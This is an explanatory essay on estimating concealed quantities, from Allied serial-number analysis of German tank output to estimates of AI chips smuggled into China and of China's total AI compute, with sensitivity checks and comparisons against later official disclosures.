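The real serial numbers had gaps. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, describe a sample of about 1,200 tank chassis numbers, many of them from captured log books and repair records. Manufacturers received separate bands of numbers and began each new model at a round hundred, which left numbers unused. For one type of tank, 42% of the sampled numbers fell in the first quarter of a block of a hundred and only 10% in the last quarter, so the analysts estimated how many numbers had never been used and subtracted them. Gearbox numbers ran in one or two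 unbroken series and provided a check.

After the war, the records of Germany's armaments ministry showed how well the method had worked:

| Tanks per month | Actual output | From serial numbers | Other Allied intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The estimates from serial numbers were 39% too high for the first month and within 10% of the actual figure for the other two. The other intelligence estimates were between four and a half and eight times too high. Ruggles and Brodie blame contradictory reports from agents and prisoners, which could support almost any figure and so left analysts to rely on what seemed reasonable to them.

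Analysts could estimate production from very few captured tanks. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Western Allies had only two Panther tanks to examine. Each rubber tyre on the wheels carried the number of the mould that made it. On one tank, about 20 tyres came from the same company and the highest mould number was 77, so the formula gives about 80 moulds. Using British tyre makers' figures for how much a mould could produce, the analysts estimated 270 Panthers a month. The actual figure for February 1944 was 276. The method could not be relied on to be this accurate, because the analysts also had to assume that the tyre makers were working at full capacity and guess how many tyres went to repairs.

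An estimator can learn just as much from the failures. The estimates for assault guns, which Germany built on tank chassis, were 71% too low for 1942 and 62% too low for 1943 because the field teams had paid little attention to them; one collector was known as "Panther-happy". Separate estimates based on the guns themselves were about right, but nobody adopted them.

The first estimate for the V-2 rocket was at least 670, when Germany had built 1,900. Many early rockets belonged to a separate experimental series that Germany used up in tests, so none of them landed where the Allies could read their numbers. The estimate for the V-1 flying bomb was too high. Numbers on components implied 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944, but a shortage of sheet metal had delayed final assembly, and Germany probably completed no more than 6,000.

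Serial numbers are less useful for counting smuggled chips, because smuggled chips aren't numbered separately. If a chip company numbers all its chips in order, the highest number on a smuggled chip indicates how many chips the company has made, not how many were smuggled. Serial numbers can still show where a particular item came from. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), the Taiwanese company Gigabyte used them to trace a rack of 72 restricted Blackwell chips found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia.

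### Two overlapping lists

Ecologists count animals that they can't see all at once by *capture-recapture*. They catch some, mark them and let them go, then later catch a second batch and see how many have marks. The method also works with two lists of anything, provided somebody can tell which entries are on both:

total ≈ entries on list A × entries on list B ÷ entries on both

Suppose journalists have found 40 smuggling operations and prosecutors have found 30, with 12 on both lists. The prosecutors found 12 of the journalists' 40, or 30%. If their 30 operations are also 30% of all operations, there are 100 in total. The two lists contain 58 different operations, so another 42 would remain unknown. Chance alone makes the total uncertain, with a 90% range of roughly 70 to 130.

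The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an operation no more or less likely to be on the other. But journalists read indictments and prosecutors read newspapers, so the lists usually overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low. If 24 operations were on both lists, the estimate would fall to 50. Large operations also increase the overlap and lower the estimate, because they are easier for everyone to find. The estimate leaves out any operation that neither group could ever find.

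Capture-recapture can badly underestimate a total when the two lists aren't independent, as Epoch AI's evidence on smuggled chips shows. Epoch lists 12 cases in which chips left legitimate supply chains and, separately, six individual sellers inside China. Five of the six sellers also appear among the 12 cases. Capture-recapture would give 12 × 6 ÷ 5, or about 14 operations in total, which would mean that investigators had found nearly all of them. But a newspaper had reported more than 70 active sellers in 2024. The lists overlap because the same news articles described both ends of a deal.

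### When the hider reacts

Smugglers and governments may study the methods used to estimate what they conceal. During World War II, Germany replaced the manufacturers' names on its tanks with codes for security but left the serial numbers in order, so the Allies could still use them to estimate production. Random serial numbers would have made the Allies' formula useless, and large unused gaps would have made the estimate too high unless the analysts noticed them.

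A reaction can also reverse the usual error in capture-recapture. If an operation shuts down or changes its habits once journalists have exposed it, prosecutors are less likely to find it later. The overlap between the journalists' and prosecutors' findings shrinks, so the estimated total rises even though the true number may have fallen.

Detection rates go out of date as behavior changes. Smugglers may become more careful after a large prosecution, and governments may inspect more. A rate based on 2024 cases therefore needs a wider range when an estimator applies it to 2026, especially because the United States tightened its licensing rules for Southeast Asia in November of that year. A fall in public advertisements for banned chips is also ambiguous, because sellers may have left the business or just stopped advertising.

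### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much compute smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. It leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, which US rules generally allow.

Indictments and news investigations describe about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI calls this total "neither a ceiling nor a floor". Courts haven't ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

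Two cases account for almost 90% of it. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about 141,000 H100e. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest that most of the servers did. Epoch AI used a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

The other large case is inferred from missing chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI counted the other 50,000 as 111,000 H100e, assuming most were Blackwells. It allowed for anywhere from none to all of them having gone to China. With the lowest values for both cases, the known total would be only about 100,000 H100e.

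Epoch AI then corrected for false or exaggerated reports, assuming that about 80% of what they describe is accurate, and for undetected smuggling. Its median detection rate was 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expected a higher rate than for drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often reconstruct earlier deals from the records. Using the middle of the range for each of the two large cases, the known total is about 192,000 H100e, and a rough version of the calculation is:

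192,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

Epoch AI's full simulation gave a median of 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. In the rough version, lowering only the detection rate from 80% to 10% raises the result from 190,000 to 1.5 million, so this one borrowed number can produce nearly the whole range. A note to the estimate gives the rate as 10% to 60% instead, which would raise the low end to about 255,000.

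Another weakness is that the estimate relies on two large cases. If the Supermicro case had never come to light, the same calculation would have given about 270,000 H100e, less than half as much. Multiplying by a detection rate works well when there are many cases of similar size, but here one indictment more or less can double or halve the answer.

Epoch AI made a second estimate from the market inside China, multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, for which there was less reporting. Sales per seller ranged from 204 to 12,000 chips a year. For April to July 2025, it allowed for much larger sellers. The US government had restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and the Financial Times reported that over $1 billion of banned chips entered China in those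 months. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers in this market, and scaled up the result to include the rest.

The simulation required an assumption about how closely sellers' volumes rise and fall together. Giving every seller the same randomly drawn volume produced an unrealistically wide range, while drawing each seller's volume independently made it too narrow. Epoch AI therefore combined a factor shared across the whole market with individual variation for each seller. The resulting median was about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

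Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and reach somebody in China, so the two methods estimate the same quantity. Epoch AI combined them by repeatedly drawing a value from each and averaging the pair, with more weight on the diversion estimate. The median was 660,000 H100e, about a third of China's total compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

That range is narrower than either of the two it combines, which is justified only if their errors are independent. If both estimates are lognormal and diversion gets 60% of the weight, averaging independent draws closely reproduces the published figures. A mixture, in which each round uses one estimate or the other, would give a median of about 590,000 and a range of 190,000 to 1.9 million. The mixture seems safer because both estimates rely partly on the same news investigations, and because their ranges are so wide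 that their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

After Epoch AI published its April estimate, The Information alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move around 240,000 Nvidia chips into China, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Reuters could not verify this. The number is larger than the total for all of Epoch AI's known cases. But an estimator who believes it shouldn't just add the chips to that total and divide by 25% again, because exposing a large operation also raises the detection rate, and the April estimate already included an allowance for undiscovered operations.

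### An earlier estimate from online listings

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a Center for a New American Security paper, estimates that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Part of their evidence came from a search of three Chinese websites, which found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for individual chips on cards. Some sellers on one site stated how much stock they had. The averages were about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings, so if the other sellers had as much:

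57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000 chips

Grunewald and Fist warn that some listings were probably fake or for counterfeit goods, that several sellers may have advertised the same stock, and that the largest deals probably never appear online. They therefore used the listings mainly as evidence that a market existed. The result measures stock on one date, while 140,000 is an estimate of a year's sales. If both were right, sellers would have been holding more than eight months' worth of expensive goods that quickly lose value, so probably either the listings overstate the stock or the annual estimate is too low.

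The number of sellers mattered more to Grunewald and Fist's model. The Wall Street Journal had counted about 70 in July 2024 and made direct contact with 25 of them, and the website search found a similar number. Grunewald and Fist assumed the true number could be half or double that, giving a range of 38 to 150. They assumed each seller sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month, ranging from the smallest volumes in news reports to the larger regular orders. The geometric means of the two ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips a year per seller, which multiply to about 118,000 chips a year. The model also included a 20% chance of additional large-scale smuggling through cloud companies and a 5% chance that its whole framework was wrong.

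The headline figures of 140,000 and 660,000 look far apart, but most of the gap comes from what they count. Grunewald and Fist counted chips in one year, while Epoch AI counted H100e over two, and smuggling appears to have grown a great deal in the second. Epoch AI's comparison puts both on the same basis:

| | Grunewald and Fist | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
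| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | No estimate | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |

For 2024, Epoch AI's median is 24% higher than Grunewald and Fist's estimate in chips and 54% higher in H100e. The gap is larger in H100e because Epoch AI assumed that about 83% of the smuggled chips were Hoppers and the rest mostly older A100s, while Grunewald and Fist assumed that about 67% were Hoppers. Epoch AI also had evidence from indictments and investigations that appeared after Grunewald and Fist's paper.

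The similar figures for 2024 are weak support for either estimate, because Epoch AI took its seller numbers and most of its sales volumes from Grunewald and Fist. A third estimate, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, also started from Grunewald and Fist's 2024 figure and put the total for 2024 and 2025 at 452,000 H100e. If the Wall Street Journal's count of 70 sellers was badly wrong, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

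### Trade records that don't match

Customs records are a more independent source. Both countries normally record goods that move between them, and comparing the two records is called *mirror statistics*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a comparison from September 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI concluded that this was consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled through Malaysia.

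The direction of the gap fits that explanation, because selling the chips is legal inside China, so importers there have less reason to hide them than exporters elsewhere do. If the missing $3.2 billion were all servers like those in the Supermicro case, at the same prices, it would represent about 180,000 H100e, over a quarter of Epoch AI's median.

But trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. Countries usually include international freight and insurance in the value of imports but not exports, as in the World Bank's *Malaysia Trade* figures. This difference is far too small to explain this gap, since even a 10% addition would raise $0.6 billion to only $0.66 billion. Shipments that leave in December and arrive in January also have little effect on a two-year total.

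Differences in how countries identify a trading partner could matter much more. An importing country usually records where goods were made, while an exporting country records where it believes they are going. If a company ships a server assembled in Malaysia to a buyer in Hong Kong, who sends it on to China, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong and China an import from Malaysia. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) notes that UN trade data treat Hong Kong and China as separate customs areas. Goods that only pass through a country may not count as its exports, and the two customs services may put the same machine in different product categories.

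The records also don't show which chips the servers contain. Many servers have no restricted chips, and China can import those legally. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of "computer systems" to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier. This evidence has the same problem, because the category covers far more than AI servers. Malaysia was also building its own data centres.

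Company accounts can't replace customs records here. TrendForce (2025) notes that Nvidia reports revenue by the customer's billing location, so a company with its finance office in Singapore could have sent its chips to Texas. Grunewald and Fist pointed out that Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 and argued that the region was unlikely to need so many chips, but that share doesn't establish how many chips the region received.

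An analyst could test the innocent explanations by adding exports to Hong Kong and Singapore to Malaysia's side of the comparison, and by checking whether a similar gap existed before the export controls began or exists now for unrestricted products. If the gap appeared only after the controls and only for servers, smuggling would be a much more likely cause. Even then, $3.2 billion could overstate smuggling into China, because some of the servers may have been legal, or understate it, because the comparison covers only one route.

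## Testing an estimate by sensitivity and by a second method

An estimator who doesn't yet know the true figure can still test an estimate in two ways. One is to change the inputs and see how much the result changes. The other is to estimate the same quantity again from different evidence, such as the customs records used for smuggled chips.

### Which input matters most

*Sensitivity analysis* divides the uncertainty in a result among the inputs that cause it. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from uncertainty analysis, which only measures how wide the range of possible results is. An estimator can use sensitivity analysis to decide which input to research further.

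In the simplest sensitivity test, the estimator sets every input to its middle value, then moves one input to the low and high ends of its range and records both results. The estimator returns that input to its middle value before moving the next one. Epoch AI ran such a test on its estimate of Anthropic's compute, because outsiders don't know what share of the company's power goes to Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Raising the share from 20% to 80% lowered the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million H100e to 1.11 million. Raising it from zero to 100% would lower the estimate by less than a quarter.

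The table repeats the test for all four uncertain inputs, using Epoch AI's own 90% ranges and ranking them by effect.

| Input | 90% range | Result at each end (million H100e) | High ÷ low | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total IT power | 992 to 1,889 MW | 0.86 to 1.63 | 1.90 | 81% |
| Efficiency of Nvidia and Google chips | ×0.80 to ×1.26 | 1.06 to 1.36 | 1.28 | 12% |
| Efficiency of Trainium2 | ×0.85 to ×1.21 | 1.10 to 1.30 | 1.18 | 5% |
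| Trainium2's share of power | 35% to 70% | 1.14 to 1.24 | 1.09 | under 2% |

The last column gives each input's share of the variance on the log scale. If *rᵢ* is the higher result divided by the lower one for input *i*, and the errors are independent, then

share of input *i* = (ln rᵢ)² ÷ [(ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + … + (ln rₙ)²]

Knowing Anthropic's exact power would shrink the 90% range from 0.84–1.72 million to about 1.0–1.4 million. Knowing the other three inputs instead would hardly narrow it, reducing the ratio of the high end to the low end from 2.04 to 1.9.

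Changing one input at a time is known to miss the effects of inputs changing together, even in a formula as simple as quantity times price. If quantity and price can each double, the test never shows more than a doubling, but the result quadruples when both double. Saltelli and colleagues calculate that with ten inputs, the method leaves over 99.75% of the possible combinations untested. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) reviewed more than 100 papers on valuing investments and found that most relied on this method.

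Taking logarithms solves most of this problem for a product, because each factor then adds the same amount whatever the others are. The Anthropic formula also contains a weighted average, so its shares are approximate. For other formulas, the estimator can run a Monte Carlo simulation, then rerun it with one input fixed and see how much the variance falls. *Sobol' indices* formalize this method. A first-order index gives the share of variance an input causes alone, and a total index adds its joint effects with other inputs.

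Neither the usual way of calculating these indices nor the formula above works when inputs are correlated. The easiest remedy is to treat correlated inputs as one. Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between its guesses about DeepMind's share of Google's cloud compute and its share of Google's internal compute, so the two are best tested as a single input.

To judge whether a quantity exceeds some limit, the estimator can instead split the simulated results into those above the limit and those below it, then compare the inputs in the two groups. An input with similar values in both groups has little effect on the answer.

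A variance share also depends on the ranges the estimator chose. If Epoch AI had trusted the rival's memo about Anthropic's power as much as it trusted OpenAI's statement about its own power, power's share of the variance would have fallen from 81% to 47%. An input looks unimportant when its range is too narrow, so the inputs with suspiciously narrow ranges need checking first.

Sensitivity analysis can't reveal a factor that is missing from the formula, because it varies only the inputs the formula already has. The shares add up to 100% however much the estimator has left out. Changing the inputs of the serial-number formula would not have revealed the V-2 rockets missing from the Allies' sample. A second method can expose such a gap if it doesn't leave out the same thing.

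### Two counts of China's compute

In 2026, two analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk used different methods to estimate all the AI compute available to China, and did not share their numbers until both had finished. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria counted chips and got 2.8 million H100e. In an article published the next day, Nick Corvino counted workloads and also got 2.8 million, though he quoted Zakaria's total as 2.7 million.

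Zakaria added four groups of chips:

| Source of compute | Middle value (H100e) | 90% range | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 1% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | 43% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 9% |
| Rented in other countries | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 47% |

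For a sum, the variance shares use the width of each range in H100e instead of its width on a log scale. The shares here are rough because the ranges are lopsided. Smuggled chips make up a sixth of the total but account for over two-fifths of the uncertainty. When news of the Supermicro case broke, Zakaria's median for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

The published range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, comes from adding the four low ends and the four high ends. If the errors are independent, that range is too wide, and combining them in quadrature gives roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. However, the range for rented compute may be too narrow. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100e, with the true figure probably near the lower bound if press reports are accurate. At the upper bound, China's total would be about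 10.8 million.

In the method described in ChinaTalk's companion article, Corvino first estimated that China needs 237,000 H100e running continuously for chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services. Corvino then assumed that chips deployed for inference work at 55% of capacity, which raised the estimate to about 431,000.

Training needed a different calculation. Starting from the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, Corvino added 50% for probable underreporting and built up a national total of 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips are busy for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each provides about 2,336 hours, which implies 128,000 chips. The two groups make a minimum base of about 558,000 H100e. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of China's whole fleet is operating at any moment:

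558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The 20% fleet utilisation affects the estimate more than all the inputs before it. Corvino considered 10% to 30% possible, which gives estimates from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. Varying the 55% between Corvino's limits of 40% and 70% changes the estimate only from 3.6 to 2.3 million. Business customers' use of AI models, the largest single service, ranges from 20,000 to 70,000 H100e around a central value of 50,000, which moves the estimate between 2.5 and 3.0 million. Fleet utilisation accounts for about 85% of the variance from these three inputs.

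Corvino wrote that a change of one percentage point in fleet utilisation moves the result by about 186,000 H100e. That is the average over the range from 10% to 30% (5.58 million minus 1.86 million, divided by 20 points). Because the calculation divides by utilisation, each point has a larger effect when utilisation is low. Going from 10% to 11% lowers the result by about 507,000, while going from 29% to 30% lowers it by 64,000. Near the central estimate of 20%, one point changes the result by about 140,000.

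It is also unclear what the 20% covers. Corvino had already allowed for slack among the deployed inference chips and for training chips that sit idle eight months a year. Corvino then described the final division as covering chips in reserve, in transit, between runs or not yet fully online, so idle time between training runs is counted twice. If the 20% was meant to include all idle time, the calculation should start from the average compute in use, which is 237,000 H100e for inference and about 34,000 for training. Dividing their sum by 0.20 gives only about 1.4 million H100e.

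The two articles also agree less well in their details than in their totals. Over a million of Zakaria's 2.8 million H100e are rented, and a company is unlikely to pay for rented chips and leave most of them unused. If even half of the rented chips were deployed, they would supply 513,000 of Corvino's base of 558,000. The 1.8 million H100e inside China would then supply only the remaining 45,000.

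### When agreement counts as evidence

Zakaria wrote that the match "suggests we may be on the right track", while Corvino acknowledged that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel. Corvino's caution is better justified. If neither method is biased and each errs at random by as much as its range implies, the two estimates would typically differ by about 35% and would come within 4% of each other only about one time in fifteen. So the close match was mostly luck and doesn't show that either total is accurate to within a few percent.

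A match this close is still some evidence, because it is about three times as likely if both methods are unbiased as if one is wrong by a factor of two. But the match is just as likely if both are wrong by the same factor in the same direction as if both are right.

Two estimates are independent when knowing the error in one would not help predict the error in the other. An analyst can check for this by writing out both calculations and marking every source and assumption they share. ChinaTalk's two estimates are fairly independent by this test. Zakaria relied on Epoch AI's chip counts and on Grunewald and Fist's smuggling estimate, while Corvino relied on user numbers, token volumes and DeepSeek's training hours. Zakaria's and Epoch AI's figures for smuggled chips would fail the test because both build on Grunewald and Fist's estimate.

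Separate sources don't prevent *anchoring*, the tendency to settle near a number already in mind. Corvino took the 20% from conversations and from the range people commonly proposed. The answer would have been 3.7 million at 15% and 2.2 million at 25%. Someone who already expects China to have two or three million H100e may find 20% more natural than 10%, even without having seen a colleague's result. Nothing suggests that Corvino did this knowingly. But keeping the two totals secret could not rule out anchoring, because both analysts work in a field where everyone reads the same earlier estimates.

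A stricter procedure is to write down every range and middle value before calculating anything and to publish the first result with any later revision. It also helps if a different person chooses the most influential input without knowing what the answer would be.

Independence matters most when an estimator uses the agreement to justify a narrower range. If two independent lognormal estimates have 90% ranges of ×k₁ and ×k₂ either way, the best combination has a range of ×K, where

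1 ÷ (ln K)² = 1 ÷ (ln k₁)² + 1 ÷ (ln k₂)²

Zakaria's range is about ×1.63, and Corvino's, from fleet utilisation alone, is about ×1.73. If their errors were independent, the combined range would be ×1.44, or 1.9 to 4.0 million around 2.8 million. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging the two estimates would give about ×1.57, barely narrower than Zakaria's range alone. ChinaTalk published no combined range. Its *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* gives the result as "roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million", and a reader who took that for the uncertainty range would be far too confident.

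### When methods disagree

Many disagreements between estimates disappear once both cover the same thing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, or a little over a million H100e. Zakaria's total in ChinaTalk is nearly three times that, but Epoch AI's excludes smuggled chips, rented chips, and chips from Chinese manufacturers other than Huawei. Without these, Zakaria's total falls to about 1.16 million H100e. The remaining gap is small, which is expected because Zakaria took many of the chip counts from Epoch AI.

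Differences in units cause larger gaps between estimates. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared an official Chinese total of 1,882 exaFLOP per second (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations) with the country's entries in the Top500, a list of supercomputers. The official figure counts simpler operations than the list does. Converted to the list's standard, it would be about 120 to 230 exaFLOP per second, which lowers the ratio from 6,000 to about 400 to 700. Much of the remaining gap exists because China stopped submitting its best machines to the list.

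Official figures are a better check on Zakaria's count than the workloads are. The Chinese news report *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026) gives the National Data Administration's total for the end of 2025 as 1.59 million petaFLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. An H100 performs about 0.99 petaFLOP per second in that format, so the total equals 1.6 million H100s. Zakaria's three groups of chips inside China add up to 1.8 million, or 1.4 million without the smuggled ones. This comparison requires no guess about utilisation, though a government may have reasons to overstate its capacity. The dates must also match, because Xinhua (2026) reported an official total 37% higher for the end of June.

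Another official figure seemed to contradict both analysts. Fortune (2026) reported the National Data Administration's statement that China processes 140 trillion tokens a day. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed out that this would imply 7.3 million H100e. The calculation uses Corvino's own rate for business customers, 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour:

140 trillion ÷ 24 hours ÷ 0.8 million ≈ 7.3 million H100e

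The conflict is worse than the reader suggested, because 7.3 million is the number of chips running continuously and corresponds to Corvino's 237,000. Dividing it by 55% and then by 20% gives 66 million H100e. That is more than three times all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so at least one input must be badly wrong.

The error is probably in the conversion rate. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test on 96 H100s in which each eight-chip server processed 52,300 input tokens or generated 22,300 output tokens a second. That is about 24 million or 10 million tokens per chip-hour, 12 to 30 times Corvino's rate. At those speeds, 140 trillion tokens a day would take 250,000 H100e if all the tokens were input and 580,000 if all were output. Ordinary services probably run less efficiently than a tuned test,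 but many also use smaller and cheaper models.

Corvino's article also implies a second rate, which is much closer to the test result. It assigns about 1,000 H100e to 300 million casual users at 1,000 tokens a day each, or 12.5 million tokens per H100e-hour. Smaller models for casual users could explain part of the difference between the two rates. Using a rate of 10 million for business customers would cut their share from 50,000 H100e to 4,000 and lower Corvino's total by 15%, to about 2.4 million.

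But replacing the whole 237,000 with the 250,000 to 580,000 implied by the official token count gives 2.9 to 5.9 million, even without recommendation systems and other services that don't produce tokens. This suggests that Corvino underestimated how much AI China uses, or that fleet utilisation is above 20%. Corvino warned that with this kind of method "there's always a category you didn't think of". The two divisions multiply any omission by nine, so a forgotten service that needs 45,000 H100e around the clock would add about 400,000 to the total.

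If the two methods still disagree after these checks, the estimator can drop one, combine the two or widen the range. Dropping a method is right when it contains an identifiable error, as with the 7.3 million figure, or clearly needs more guesses than the other, as with Epoch AI's spending-based estimate for OpenAI, but not when its answer merely looks inconvenient.

Mixing the two estimates suits cases where only one of two readings is right, as with the two meanings of OpenAI's gigawatts. Widening the range is safer when both methods are probably somewhat wrong and nobody can say which is worse. For Anthropic, the memo implied 1.19 million H100e and the cloud bill about 700,000, and Epoch AI could not establish why they differed. Epoch's 90% range starts at 842,000. Extending it down to about 700,000 would have allowed for the bill being the better guide.

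## How earlier estimates compared with later disclosures

Two methods can agree because they share an error, which may go unnoticed until an official figure is disclosed. Comparing an estimate with a later disclosure is a fair test if the estimator published first, did not use the disclosed figure and measured the same thing. Few pairs meet all three conditions. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the estimate was too high, and a dash means the estimate was a single figure.

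| Quantity | Outside estimate | Range | Official figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper chips sold by October 2025 | 4.3 million, completed after the disclosure | About ×1.5 either way, typical of the database | 4 million, late 2025 | 1.08 |
| Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by October 2025 | 2.54 million, completed after the disclosure | About ×1.5 either way, typical of the database | 3 million, late 2025 | 0.85 |
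| Anthropic's compute spending, 2024 | $2.5 billion, from press reports | – | About $2.4 billion, implied in September 2026 | About 1 |
| Anthropic's compute spending, 2025 | $6.8 billion, from December 2025 reporting | – | $7.33 billion, September 2026 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic's total expenses, 2025 | $9.7 billion, from December 2025 reporting | – | $12.65 billion, September 2026 | 0.77 |
| Energy per ChatGPT query | 0.3 watt-hours (Wh), February 2025 | 0.1 to 4 Wh under other assumptions | 0.34 Wh, June 2025 | 0.88 |
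| Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 | $1 million, early 2025 | – | $294,000, September 2025 | 3.4 |
| A 100-word email written by a chatbot | 140 Wh, before June 2025 | – | 0.34 Wh per average query, June 2025 | About 400 |

### Spending and chip sales

Anthropic's spending is the best test in the table because a company must publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI had used newspaper reports to estimate 2025 spending at $6.8 billion, with $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference. It derived the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* later gave $7.33 billion from the company's prospectus, so the estimate was 7% too low. Reuters called this a threefold rise on 2024, which implies about $2.4 billion for that year, or anywhere from $2.1 billion to $2.9 billion if "threefold"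 is rounded.

The newspaper's figures for 2025 included the company's own projections, so the close match mostly shows that the reporting was good. It is weak evidence of how well outsiders can estimate spending without leaks.

The estimate of total expenses was further off. Epoch AI added $4.5 billion of revenue to a projected loss of $5.2 billion and expected the result, $9.7 billion, to be close to the final accounts. The actual figure was $12.65 billion. Part of the gap is probably a difference in definition, because the projected loss excluded depreciation and some other costs. Subtracting compute from each total leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else in the estimate, compared with $5.3 billion in the accounts. The $2.9 billion figure is affected by errors in both the estimated total and the compute estimate.

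A leaked figure for Anthropic's spending on Amazon's cloud was a lower bound on its total compute spending. OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* quoted the writer Ed Zitron's report that Anthropic had spent $2.66 billion on Amazon's cloud in the first nine months of 2025. Sacra, which researches private companies, later put Anthropic's spending on all compute and infrastructure in the same period at $4.381 billion. Zitron had made clear that the leaked figure excluded Google, and treating it as the total would have given an estimate 39% below Sacra's.

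These disclosures directly test only the spending estimates, but they also allow an indirect test of the chip estimate. Subtracting the nine-month figure from the annual one leaves $2.95 billion for the last quarter of 2025, or $11.8 billion a year. Spending was growing. If it had reached an annual rate of $12.5 billion by the end of December, the AI Chip Users documentation's estimate of 1.19 million H100e would imply that Anthropic paid about $1.20 per H100e-hour. At the $1.30 to $1.60 that a survey found for long contracts in August 2025, the same money would pay for 0.9 to 1.1 million H100e, which is in the lower half of the published range of 0.84 to 1.72 million. The middle estimate could still be right if Anthropic's Amazon and Google chips were cheap enough.

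Spending has since become a less reliable way to estimate chip counts. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute costs rose to 58% of revenue last quarter, filing shows*, reported that Anthropic bought about half of its third-quarter 2026 compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts.

There is no clean comparison for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* predicted in 2025 that the company's cloud bill for the year would exceed $15 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* later described the $50 billion planned for 2026 as triple the 2025 amount, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. But it isn't clear whether "triple" came from OpenAI's president or from Epoch AI's own estimate of 2025 spending, which would not be an independent check. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports from a leaked financial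 statement that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs, or about $17 billion, went to Microsoft. Some of that may have paid for things other than compute, and OpenAI also rented compute from other suppliers.

The Nvidia comparison is a weaker test than it looks, because Epoch AI finished its sales model after Nvidia's Jensen Huang had given the totals, and raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly because of them. Higher prices mean fewer chips for the same revenue, so this brought the estimate closer to Huang's 4 million. At $25,000 a chip, a price in line with press reports for those years, $126 billion of revenue would have given 5 million chips, about a quarter more than Huang's total. Epoch AI describes no such adjustment for Blackwell, so the model's 15% shortfall for those chips is probably a better guide to its accuracy.

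### Energy per query

Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* published every step of its estimate four months before OpenAI gave a figure. It assumed a reply of 500 tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters, which takes 10¹⁴ operations. It also assumed H100s working at 10% utilisation and drawing 70% of a peak of 1,500 watts each, including overheads:

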